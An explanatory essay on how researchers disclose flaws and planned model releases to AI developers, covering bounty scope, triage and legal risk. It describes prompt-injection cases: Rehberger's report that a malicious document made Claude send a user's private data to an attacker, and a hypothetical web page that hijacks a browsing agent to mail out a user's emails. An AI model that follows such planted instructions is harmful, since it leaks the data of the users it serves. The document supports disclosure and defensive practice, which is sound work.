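| Somebody also read the full report | 129 | 96 |
| The site was then safe | 96 | 32 |

The number of opened emails is a minimum, because some mail programs don't load images. Even so, most reports that led to no action were never read. Operators who read the report were fairly likely to act if they ran the first kind of site, which takes some technical skill. WordPress users often did nothing, and their sites had usually gone longer without new content.

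Across all the batches, about 24% of the notified sites that exposed their code became safe, compared with 13% of the comparison group. For WordPress, the figures were about 17% and 14%. A first reminder after two weeks led to more repairs of exposed code, but a second did not.

Many of the addresses didn't exist. In the first round, 85% of emails to security@ addresses bounced, as did 62% of those to info@. Spam filters probably caught many of the rest. Among sites exposing code, the researchers recorded an opened email for only 10% of those that used Google for email, compared with 45% for Microsoft and 37% for other providers.

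Distrust was another obstacle. People told the researchers that the email looked like phishing, and one American had never heard of Saarland University. Several disliked having to follow a link for the details, so a researcher is better off putting the whole finding in the message. It is less clear how much the sender's name matters, since an earlier experiment by Cetin and colleagues found that the sender's reputation made no difference to repairs.

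For sites that had not reacted, the researchers also looked up contact details by hand and sent letters, filled in web forms, used social media and telephoned. Eight of the 46 operators they telephoned went on to read the report, but none of the 91 they emailed at an address found on the site did. The work took about 60 hours for 364 sites. That much effort per site would be impractical for 20,000 websites but reasonable for someone trying to reach one laboratory.

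None of these studies counted release notices, and their percentages are not good estimates of how often AI laboratories answer them. The website notices were mass mailings, often to people who had forgotten they had a website, whereas a laboratory has paid staff and a researcher can write it a personal letter. But I think messages to laboratories can get lost in the same places, because a laboratory can also have a dead address, a strict spam filter or a suspicious employee.

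### Four outcomes that look alike to the sender

An empty inbox can mean several different things, and the right next step depends on which of them happened.

| What happened | Example | What the sender can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody received the message | Most of the emails that Stock and colleagues sent to security@ addresses | A bounce, or nothing at all if a spam filter caught it |
| Somebody received it and ignored it | 274 sites where somebody opened an email but read no report and left the code exposed | Nothing, and the problem remains |
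| Somebody acted on it without replying | DeepSeek, which closed an exposed database after a warning | Nothing in the inbox, but the problem disappears |
| Somebody closed it as out of scope | A bounty platform that takes reports only about its own customers | At most a standard notice, and the problem remains |

The last outcome can come with an automatic email and still feel like silence, because nobody who could fix the problem has considered it. (What developers count as in scope is a matter for the next section.)

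Someone who has reported a flaw can often check whether it is still there. This works well for an exposed database and less well for a hosted model, which may answer differently each time or change version without notice. Someone who has sent a release notice can't check for a response this way, because the model on the replicator's computer looks the same whether the developer spent a month preparing for the release or never opened the email.

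A repair without a reply doesn't prove that anyone read the message. In the 2017 experiment, 13% of the sites exposing their code became safe within six weeks although nobody had written to them. A repair half an hour after the email is unlikely to be a coincidence, but one two months later could well be.

### No published address

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its chatbot topped Apple's US download chart. Wiz examined DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could read and control. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats.

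Wiz did not know whom to tell about the exposed DeepSeek database. According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, DeepSeek was about a year old and reportedly had no public relations staff. Wiz sent the details to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. It got no reply, but the database was secure within half an hour.

This worked because the message required little of its reader. Any engineer at DeepSeek would have understood that strangers could read the company's database. A release notice requires a decision, and a junior employee who receives one on LinkedIn may not know who could make it. Writing to everyone also spreads the secret to people who don't need to know it. That was a reasonable risk when the database was already open to the internet, but it would not be for a dangerous method that only the finder knew.

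In its own account, Wiz wrote only that it had disclosed the problem immediately and that DeepSeek had "promptly secured" it. Readers could easily assume that DeepSeek had replied. Published disclosure timelines may well undercount unanswered messages in this way, because few people care whether the developer replied once the problem is fixed.

Researchers who report flaws in ordinary software have the same difficulty. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contact details and making sure messages arrive as a challenge for researchers who must notify many parties at once.

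### A notice to the wrong person

In 2025, an employee of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, mistakenly put a file on GitHub that contained a private key to the company's models. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for such leaks, detected the key on 2 March and automatically emailed the employee. Almost two months of silence followed. GitGuardian could have recognized from the employee's x.ai address that the key was an AI company's own, but the alert was one of hundreds and no human looked at it.

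At the end of April, an independent researcher, Philippe Caturegli, found the key, which still worked, and posted about it publicly on LinkedIn, tagging GitGuardian. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which appeared to be for use with SpaceX and Tesla data.

GitGuardian then had to find out how to tell the company. xAI's website had no security.txt, a standard file in which organisations list their security contacts. The one on x.com, the social network also owned by Elon Musk, had expired in January 2024. xAI's security page was mostly about how the company protected users' data. There was also a bug bounty programme run through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for many companies, but GitGuardian didn't want a reward and had had bad experiences reporting leaks that way. After searching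 for a few hours, it emailed safety@x.ai on 30 April.

xAI replied 12 hours later and asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through HackerOne. A few hours after that, the file disappeared from GitHub and the key stopped working, but nobody told GitGuardian. If it had resubmitted the report, it might have learned only then that the report was invalid because the problem no longer existed.

Two separate failures occurred, and GitGuardian shares the blame for the first. Emailing the person who posted a key is sensible for a hobbyist, who can replace it himself, but a company employee may not recognise the alert, may take it for spam, or may not want to tell his manager. Nobody outside xAI knows which of these happened, if any. The second failure was in April, when the message reached people who could act and they did so within a day, but they communicated poorly with the finder about it.

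A private warning to an individual may not fix a leak even when he heeds it. In a similar leak that July, Caturegli privately alerted a US government employee who had published another xAI key. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the key was promptly removed from GitHub but remained active. Anyone who had already copied it could therefore still use it until somebody cancelled it.

A paper's lead author is in a similar position to the xAI employee. He is the easiest person for an outside researcher to find and knows the work best, but he may have no say in the company's response. It is therefore worth asking him in the first line of a release notice to forward it to whoever decides on releases.

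### Staff turnover and legal caution

The contact address printed on a paper stays the same when its author changes jobs. Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark was head of OpenAI's policy team when he called Leahy. Both later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Anyone who wrote to their old addresses after that relied on someone at OpenAI to read the message and pass it on.

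Turnover is easy to miss in the statistics. When Raff could not find a current address, he recorded the authors as not contacted, so his 52% excludes people he could not reach. In the website study, Stock and colleagues followed up with 360 operators who had opened the report on WordPress but fixed nothing. Only 15 replied, and three of those seemed unaware of the first message, although somebody at their site had opened it. The researchers attributed this to large teams or a change of staff.

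Legal caution is harder to document because a company that doesn't reply on its lawyers' advice usually won't disclose that advice. A reply can create a record that the company knew about a flaw on a certain date, and the sender may publish the reply. The closest thing to a documented AI case is OpenAI's worry about trade secrets when it tried to coordinate with other groups in 2019. The same worry could easily stop an employee from answering a student, especially if the question seemed unimportant and the employee had to ask a lawyer first.

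Silence is not always a sign of legal caution. xAI and its employee also did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions about the leaked key, but companies ignore journalists for many reasons.

### Overload

Often only a few people read these messages. When Stock and colleagues surveyed website operators, 53% of those who answered the question said that exactly one person handled security problems, and 5% said that nobody did. Large AI companies have more staff, but they receive far more mail. A message can fail because the recipient overlooks, misunderstands or distrusts it, and *Make notifications great again* notes that these problems increase with the number of notices.

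Chatbots have made this worse by making it easy to write a convincing report about a vulnerability that doesn't exist, which an engineer may need hours to disprove. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, complained about such reports throughout 2025. At the end of January 2026 he closed curl's bug bounty, hoping to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

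I think that was a reasonable decision for a project with a handful of people reading reports, although it meant that people who sent careful reports no longer got paid. The decision is weaker evidence about AI companies, which can afford to hire more readers. But they face the same problem of telling a serious message from one that only sounds plausible, and some kinds of AI flaw are harder to check than a bug in a program, because readers can't dismiss every report of a chatbot's strange answers by looking at the code.

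Busy readers look for quick signs that a message is worth their time, such as a familiar name or a known university. A student who has rebuilt a model at home has neither, so her message may be ignored even if it is honest. She can still include evidence that is hard to fake and quick to check. She might list a few of her copy's test scores beside the original's published scores, and put the planned release date in the subject line.

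Senders get overloaded as well. GitGuardian had the important fact about the xAI key, an email address, on 2 March but missed it because its system was sending so many other alerts. Automated scanning finds more problems than people can follow up, so the finder may assume that an alert has worked when nobody has read it.

### Does it help to write to several addresses?

Suppose a researcher emails three addresses at a company, and each email has an independent 50% chance of getting a reply. The chance that none gets a reply is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%. Under these assumptions, three emails would be a fairly reliable way to reach the company.

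But the three addresses may all lead to the same desk. Suppose that 40% of the time the desk is so far behind that nobody reads anything new, and that the rest of the time each message has a five in six chance of an answer. Each address still answers half the time overall, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. The chance of hearing nothing from any of them is now

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³ ≈ 0.403,

or about 40%, more than three times the first figure. Almost all of it comes from the times when the desk is swamped, and a fourth or fifth email would hardly reduce it. If the desk is swamped only 20% of the time, and each address still answers half the time overall, the figure is about 24%. In the worst case a single person either answers everything or answers nothing, and three emails fail exactly as often as one, at 50%.

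The website study offers a rough check on how much this matters in practice. Stock and colleagues sent each site's notice to up to five addresses and recorded which emails somebody opened. If the addresses were independent, their separate open rates would imply at least one opened email at 33% of the sites exposing code and 26% of the WordPress sites. The actual figures were 32% and 27%, so the addresses behaved almost as if they were independent, which is more encouraging than the example of the single desk.

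I would not rely on this too much. Someone who has opened one copy of an email has little reason to open the next, which would hide some of the overlap between addresses. At a small business, info@ may well go to a receptionist while the registration contact goes to whoever built the site, so the addresses often did reach different people. A laboratory that sends all its outside mail through one triage system would be closer to the single desk.

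A researcher should therefore choose recipients who don't depend on one another. Writing to one of the paper's authors, the policy team and an acquaintance at the company is more likely to get a reply than writing to three shared inboxes. The message should name everyone who has received it. Otherwise each recipient may assume that a colleague is dealing with it, or two may start separate conversations with the sender.

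## Which reporting channels do AI developers offer, and what do they accept?

Some AI companies publish a disclosure policy, which explains how to report a vulnerability or flaw and what the company promises in return. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such policies at 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reports. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% took reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 vendors listed a dedicated address or channel with at most a few lines of text.

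The researchers took their list of companies from nine product categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. It includes developers of large models and makers of coding assistants and data-science tools, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website. To find each company's reporting channels, they looked for a security.txt file, searched the main bounty platforms and the web, and checked the company's own site. They may have missed a few channels, though an outsider trying to report a flaw would probably miss the same ones.

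Large developers were much more likely than average to have a reporting channel. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had none, compared with 68% of those selling data-science and machine-learning platforms. A researcher with a finding about a well-known chatbot can therefore usually find a reporting form, but the form may not accept that kind of finding.

### What the policies accept

Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI issues in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by its function, such as listing an eligible flaw or explaining an exclusion. To test the method, two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high enough to trust the labels in general, though not every one (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

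The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of problem. Prompt injection means planting instructions in something an AI system reads, such as a web page, so that the system follows them. Model extraction means stealing a model, or secret details about it, by sending it queries.

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---:|---:|
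| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (confident falsehoods) | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, companies readily accept reports of problems described by their effect on security, such as one customer reading another's data, even if an AI model caused them. They are less consistent about problems named after a technique, and they exclude most problems that consist only of what the model said. Nearly every policy that mentions model extraction accepts reports of it, which helps protect the companies' own property.

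The wording of a report may therefore affect whether a developer accepts it. A researcher could accurately describe the same finding as "A stranger can read your customers' messages", which almost every policy covers, or as "I jailbroke your assistant", which most exclude. This is an inference, because the study compared policies and not what happened to individual reports, but a researcher can easily put the effect in the first line.

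### Welcoming, silent and closed companies

Piao and colleagues classed the vendors as proactive, silent or restrictive. The 46 proactive vendors give some guidance on AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invite such reports and explain with examples what counts. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, only add AI products or types of attack to their existing lists. The other eight exclude AI issues from their main programmes but accept them without payment through a separate form or address.

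The largest group is the 115 silent vendors, whose policies have not been updated for AI. These vendors may still act on AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed prompt-injection flaws although its policy never mentions them. Forty-nine of the silent vendors use an outside bounty platform whose form lets a finder select an AI category, but the finder cannot tell beforehand whether the company will accept the report.

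The label "restrictive" is misleading for the last 103 vendors, because only seven of them have decided to refuse AI reports. Those seven include the travel site Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank, which called its exclusion temporary. The other 96 have no reporting channel for anything, perhaps because they are young companies that have not set one up yet. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because 46 proactive vendors and seven refusers make 53, but only 48 vendors are said to have policies that mention AI.

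These policies also change quickly. At least twenty companies revised their rules on AI in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025. The researchers counted OpenAI among the eight companies that offer only a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI issues, but that is already out of date.

### The channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI now has four main channels for reporting problems. Its security bounty, run on the platform Bugcrowd, covers conventional vulnerabilities in its products. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this programme also takes submissions through Bugcrowd. A private programme pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat OpenAI's biology safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across many harmful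 questions. OpenAI takes reports of any other problem with a model's behaviour through a feedback form and offers no reward for them.

Anthropic's channels are similar but harder to follow. Since May 2026 it has directed all security reports to its bug bounty on HackerOne, which covers its infrastructure and code. Researchers can apply to join a separate bounty for jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen conversations with Claude. Anyone can also use the form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) to submit a universal jailbreak that extracts information about biological threats.

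Anthropic has published two email addresses for reporting ordinary jailbreaks and other safety concerns. The bounty rules list modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, while Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), on its website, lists usersafety@anthropic.com. Both may well reach the same people. A finder who isn't sure which to use can send one email to both, so that each recipient can see that the other was contacted.

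| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Security reports | Bounty on Bugcrowd; disclosure@openai.com | Bounty on HackerOne |
| Paid safety reports | Safety Bug Bounty; private biology bounty | Bounty for jailbreaks of its classifiers, by application |
| Other safety reports | Model-behaviour form | Two email addresses; form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats |
| Outside the security bounty | Content of prompts and responses, unless there is a separate, verifiable security impact | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
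| First response | Aims for three business days on vulnerabilities | Three business days for submissions under its disclosure rules |
| Release notice | No stated route; research papers go to disclosure@openai.com | No stated route; asks for publication plans with a vulnerability report |

OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports within three business days under its policy on numbering vulnerabilities, which excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar issues. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a "submission" in the same time, but it is unclear whether an email about a jailbreak counts as one. Someone who reports a stolen password can therefore be more confident of an acknowledgement than someone who reports that a chatbot encourages self-harm.

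Other large developers had partly adopted separate treatment by August 2025, when Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies. Google ran an Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program for problems caused by misuse of a product's features, and rated reports by impact and probability. Microsoft published a severity table specifically for AI systems and revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the sample. Meta explained what would reduce the payment for a report, but excluded some problems because they could not "consistently be reproduced".

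GitGuardian found that xAI had several reporting channels but had not connected them, and Wiz found no obvious channel at DeepSeek.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a researcher finds that a web page can take control of OpenAI's browsing agent and make it send a user's private emails to a stranger. OpenAI's rules are detailed enough to work out how they would apply to this case.

The right place for her report is the Safety Bug Bounty, which names this problem. She might instead choose the model-behaviour form, because the model's behaviour is the cause, or the security bounty, because the effect is a leak of private data. Choosing the security bounty by mistake may not matter much, because OpenAI says its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. It doesn't say that reports sent through the model-behaviour form can be passed on.

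Reports then go through triage, a first sorting by validity, urgency and responsible team. A reviewer checks whether the report falls within the rules, whether another finder reported the problem first, and whether there is enough information to test it. Under Anthropic's rules, the company can close a report as "Not Applicable" if an automated scanner or AI system wrote it, nobody checked it, and the problem it describes is false or merely theoretical. Anthropic also requires a working demonstration with each submission. These rules have become more important as the number of reports has grown. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reported on a freeze of that programme in October 2026, when technology companies were complaining about large numbers of poorly researched reports generated with AI.

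If the report passes triage, an engineer tries to reproduce the attack. OpenAI requires a hijacking of this kind to work at least 50% of the time, but its announcement does not specify how many attempts to make. A short test is unreliable. If the engineer tries ten times and requires five successes, an attack that works 60% of the time will fail about 17% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time will pass about 37% of the time. The researcher can help by reporting how many attempts she made, how many failed, and the dates and version tested.

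A threshold like this is sensible because it keeps engineers from chasing flukes, and the company needs an attack to work fairly reliably to see what it is fixing. But it is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who can put a page in front of many people does not need a reliable method. If the attack works only one time in ten and the agents of 10,000 people read the page, about 1,000 of those people would have their email stolen.

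The company then rates the severity, which determines how soon engineers work on the problem and how much the finder earns. For its security bounty, OpenAI starts with Bugcrowd's standard ratings, may adjust them for likelihood or impact, and promises a detailed explanation if it lowers one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product before bonuses, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI now pays a multiple of the basic reward for a well-written report.

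Of the 33 bounty programs in Piao and colleagues' sample that published prices for AI problems, 20 used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more than for most conventional problems of similar severity, and four paid less.

Finally, the company closes the report because it has fixed the problem, judged it a duplicate, accepted the risk or decided that the report was out of scope. Even a valid, properly submitted report may earn no bounty. In July 2026 Willison (2026) described a method of extracting a user's name, home city and employer from Claude. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. That may be true, but the finder cannot check.

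A fix may also leave no public record. Security researchers track vulnerabilities through CVE identifiers, which are numbers in a shared public catalogue. OpenAI generally assigns them only for software it distributes, not for problems on its own servers. This makes sense because people mainly use the catalogue to find out what to update, and users of a hosted model have nothing to install. But if the finder in this example doesn't publish, other developers may never learn that the problem existed.

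### A report that Anthropic closed within an hour

Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a real finding much like this invented one to Anthropic through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. His account, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, describes how a malicious document could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker.

An hour later, Anthropic closed the ticket as "explicitly out of scope", explaining that this was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed and published his account, leaving out the exact text needed to repeat the attack. On 30 October he added that Anthropic had confirmed that such problems were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. He said the company attributed the mistake to a problem in its process.

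This mistake is easy to understand. Rehberger does not say which HackerOne programme he used, but the version history of Anthropic's (2026) disclosure rules there shows that at the time they covered "technical vulnerabilities" in its systems. They excluded adversarial testing of its models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". The attack depended on Claude following instructions in a document, which looks like a content issue, and on the network access that Anthropic gave Claude by default, which looks like a technical vulnerability. A triager would send the report to the safety team if they focused on what had gone wrong in the model, or to security if they focused on what the attacker obtained.

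Rehberger distinguished safety from security by who causes the harm: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." This test works well for his own case, where an outsider steals from an innocent user, but less well for a jailbreak, where the user is the adversary and any victim may be someone who has never used Claude. It also leaves open how to treat flaws that involve no adversary, such as a model giving worse advice to some groups of people, which no security team would recognise as its problem.

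Anthropic could also have defended the original decision by pointing to its documentation, where it had already warned users that Claude could be tricked into sending information to others and advised them to watch it and stop it if it did something unexpected. Rehberger answered that the default setting allowed only a short list of websites, so users could reasonably assume it was safe. His argument seems stronger, because people can't learn from a general warning that a particular protection fails, and having to watch an assistant closely defeats much of the purpose of having one.

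The first reply in this case came within an hour, far sooner than a target of three business days would require, but it was wrong. Developers' response targets measure how quickly somebody acknowledges a report, so a company could meet them every time while closing reports that it should investigate.

After Rehberger published information about the problem, Anthropic told him that it was in scope, according to SecurityWeek. This doesn't prove that publicity changed the decision, because an internal review might have caught the mistake. But Rehberger had an audience and a public record of similar work. A student without either, whose ticket was closed in an hour, might have concluded that she was wrong. She would do better to reply once, quoting the rule and explaining in two sentences what an attacker gains and from whom. If that fails, she can write to a second address at the company and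 mention the ticket number.

After the report was accepted, PromptArmor, a security company, wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it, and that the problem also affected Cowork, a newer product.

Anthropic did not change the relevant exclusions when it revised its disclosure rules in February 2026. The bounty rules that replaced those rules in May are somewhat clearer. They no longer exclude all adversarial testing, and their examples of what is out of scope include jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but not data theft. But they still contrast "infrastructure and code" with "model content and responses", and an attack that uses one to exploit the other could confuse another triager. Stating that prompt injection is in scope when it exposes somebody else's data would remove most of the doubt.

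### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its security bounty mainly because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Solving them may take substantial research, and the company says its researchers can make better use of reports submitted through the proper form. A bounty normally pays for a flaw that an engineer can fully fix, but blocking one phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards may leave many others that still work.

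Piao and colleagues find this uncomfortable because it suggests that companies are selling products they know they can never fully fix. They also point out that conventional software has the same weakness. Browser makers pay for vulnerability reports even though nobody expects the next repair to remove every vulnerability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, which also supports accepting reports. Even if the repair doesn't last, it may make the next attack harder.

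The companies also weaken the argument by paying for some jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that Anthropic was offering rewards of up to $15,000 in a programme for selected applicants. OpenAI has raised the reward for a universal jailbreak in its private biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000. These jailbreaks cannot be much easier to fix than others, but the possible harm is very serious, and the company has defined in advance what a successful attack must do, so it can judge the result.

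Google instead gave the reason that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". This is persuasive if the jailbreak only makes a chatbot swear. OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, and few people would want engineers to spend their time on those. But Google's argument fails if the session produces a convincing fraud or help with a weapon, because the person harmed is outside the session, and the privacy of the conversation protects only other users of the chatbot.

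Several companies said the behaviour was expected, or that it had no demonstrable effect on security. The second claim is often correct, but it only shows that the security team is the wrong recipient. A hallucinated medical dose, for example, breaks no access rule but could still kill somebody. Amazon's policy more carefully described such problems as matters of responsible AI use, which at least suggests that handling them is somebody's job.

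The time it takes to read the reports may be the best reason, though it isn't among those that Piao and colleagues counted. People can easily produce many variations of a jailbreak, especially with the help of another chatbot. If a company paid even $100 for each, it would receive thousands of near-duplicates and have trouble finding the few that mattered. The trouble with curl's bounty, and now with Google's, suggests that this concern is real. Restricting payment to a narrow target and to people who have applied is a reasonable response.

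The critics' best evidence is the mismatch between the issues companies accept and the failures that become public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of vendors accepted such issues as vulnerabilities.

This comparison shows less than it seems to, because the database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a racist chatbot than about a quietly repaired leak. An incident also differs from a flaw that an outsider could have reported, since a single offensive answer may reveal nothing the company didn't know. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated channels for safety reports, better monitoring of trends, and enough shared data for outside researchers to study the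 harm. They do not argue that companies should include all these problems in their bounties.

At present, the reports that take the most judgement to assess tend to go to the channels where developers promise the least. A company can decline to pay for most jailbreaks and still give each report a reference number, name the team handling it, and say when the case is closed. These steps cost little compared with a bounty, and the finder would not have to guess what silence means.

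### No form for a release notice

Anthropic's vulnerability reporting process is even less suited to a researcher who has rebuilt a withheld model. Anthropic asks that a report include the vulnerability's type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it and any recommended repair. The researcher could hardly provide these, because she has no fault in Anthropic's systems to describe. A reviewer who followed the rules would have to close her report as out of scope, which would probably be the right decision.

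The policy asks finders to include "any plans or intentions for public disclosure". A release notice needs to convey the same information, but this request is meant for coordinating the announcement of a vulnerability. It gives the person reading the form no guidance on what to do about model weights that will go online on a set date.

The closest thing to a suitable address is disclosure@openai.com. In its bounty rules, OpenAI invites researchers to use it for papers on model safety, "the disclosure of model weights, training data, and related concerns", and says it may offer rewards in very limited cases. The mention of weights probably refers to research on how they could leak, not plans to publish a copy. Still, whoever reads that inbox should expect unpublished work from academics, so it is a better choice than a form for software bugs.

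If the Brown students were about to publish their copy of GPT-2 today, they would have more places to write to than in 2019, but still no obvious one. They could write to the disclosure address as well as to an author of the paper and the policy team. The subject line should say that the message is about a planned release, not a vulnerability, because someone triaging vulnerability reports may otherwise close it after finding no vulnerability.

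A developer could fix this by adding a paragraph to its disclosure page. There it would need to give the address of an inbox that a policy team monitors, list what a notice should include, such as the model's size, test scores and planned publication date, and state how soon somebody will reply. It should also state that a notice is not a request for permission. Otherwise a researcher might reasonably worry that the bounty's confidentiality rules apply to her own model, and decide it is safer not to tell the company anything.

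## What legal and contractual risks does a reporting researcher take?

A researcher who reports a flaw in a hosted model has often broken the developer's rules to find it, and her report describes how she did it. The developer can close her account and might be able to sue her. If she reports through a bounty program, she may also have agreed not to publish without permission. The documented penalty for testing AI models is usually a lost account, though lawsuits are the most frightening risk.

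Outside researchers who rebuild a model from published papers, as the Brown students did, generally risk less because they don't need an account with the developer and may never have accepted its terms. They risk more if they accept early access under a contract that restricts publication, as OpenAI's GPT-2 partners did.

### Terms of service and lost accounts

Hosted models usually come with a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, and terms of service, the contract that makes the policy binding. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many common methods of safety research, including jailbreaks. The companies wrote these rules to stop malicious users but did not clearly exempt people who test a model to report what it does.

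Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They kept most of the details private to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. The team had also mostly spoken to people who went ahead with their research, and could not count those who were too worried to start.

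In the best-known case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, without warning or explanation, while he was testing whether its image generator copied existing works. It gave no refunds and blocked payment cards and email addresses, so starting again was expensive. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users infringed copyright at its expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen opened two more accounts after two bans and finished the project.

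Suspensions can also affect which flaws become public. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study of jailbreaks that left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. A company that bans testers quickly may therefore look safer than one that tolerates them. Researchers can avoid suspension by testing models they can download, such as Meta's Llama, but the results tell them little about a hosted product.

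### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A company could argue that someone who broke its terms had no authorisation to test its model. It is unclear how well this argument would work against a person who only typed unusual questions into a chatbot. But OpenAI made a related argument when The New York Times sued it over copyright, claiming that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking. A student who received a legal letter making such a claim might delete her results immediately because, unlike a newspaper, she could not afford to contest it.

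The same law has criminal penalties. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged", and CyberScoop reported in 2026 that newer protections for AI researchers build on that policy. The policy defines good faith in terms of finding and correcting security flaws, so it doesn't clearly cover someone who studies whether a chatbot discriminates. It also doesn't stop a company from suing. The department can revise the policy without a vote in Congress, so a researcher should check the current text before relying on it.

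Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other untrustworthy behaviour. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended against it, largely because she thought researchers probably didn't need it.

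She considered three barriers that the researchers said they had to get past:

| Barrier | What researchers do | The Register's view |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open a new account after a ban, or break the terms while logged in | Most district courts that have considered it hold that using valid login details isn't circumvention |
| Limits on the number of queries | Slow down, or connect from different internet addresses | Slowing down is closer to obeying the limit than evading it |
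| Safety filters and training | Write jailbreak prompts | The safeguards don't control access to a work, and the system processes these prompts like any others |

This is fairly reassuring for anyone who only writes prompts. But the U.S. Copyright Office had limited evidence, and the Register added that she was not approving the conduct. The reassurance doesn't extend to breaking into an account system, and a court could disagree with her about the rest.

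The Register also concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change. She cited Longpre and colleagues' own observation that legal protection doesn't prevent account suspensions. This is true, but it doesn't rule out the risk of a lawsuit. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, nevertheless adopted the Register's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The office reconsiders exemptions every three years, so researchers can try again.

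### Bounty secrecy and the right to publish

A researcher can also give up the right to publish by agreeing to a bounty's rules. The table compares the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, as of November 2025, with those of the programme in which Anthropic pays selected researchers to attack its classifiers.

| Clause | OpenAI security bounty | Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* |
|---|---|---|
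| Joining | Public programme; finders must follow its rules | By application, with a signed non-disclosure agreement |
| What it pays for | Security vulnerabilities | New universal jailbreaks, up to $35,000 each |
| Publishing | Only after OpenAI's security team authorises it | Only what the agreement allows |
| Timing | OpenAI "aims" to authorise release within 90 days | Depends on the agreement |
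| Who decides the reward | OpenAI, at its "sole discretion" | Anthropic, at its "sole criteria and discretion" |

Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy here than most companies would. It gives participants a set of harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get Claude to answer, so some of the sensitive material comes from Anthropic rather than from the participants. In 2024 it also gave them access to unreleased safeguards. People who accept such access can hardly expect to be free to describe everything they saw. They would still benefit from checking, before they sign, whether the agreement covers only Anthropic's material or also their own methods.

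OpenAI's clause causes trouble when the company stops replying. Suppose a student finds that one customer can read another's files. She reports it through the bounty program on 1 March, receives an acknowledgement, and hears nothing more. Day 90 passes on 30 May. On 1 June she asks permission to present the finding at a conference, and again nobody answers.

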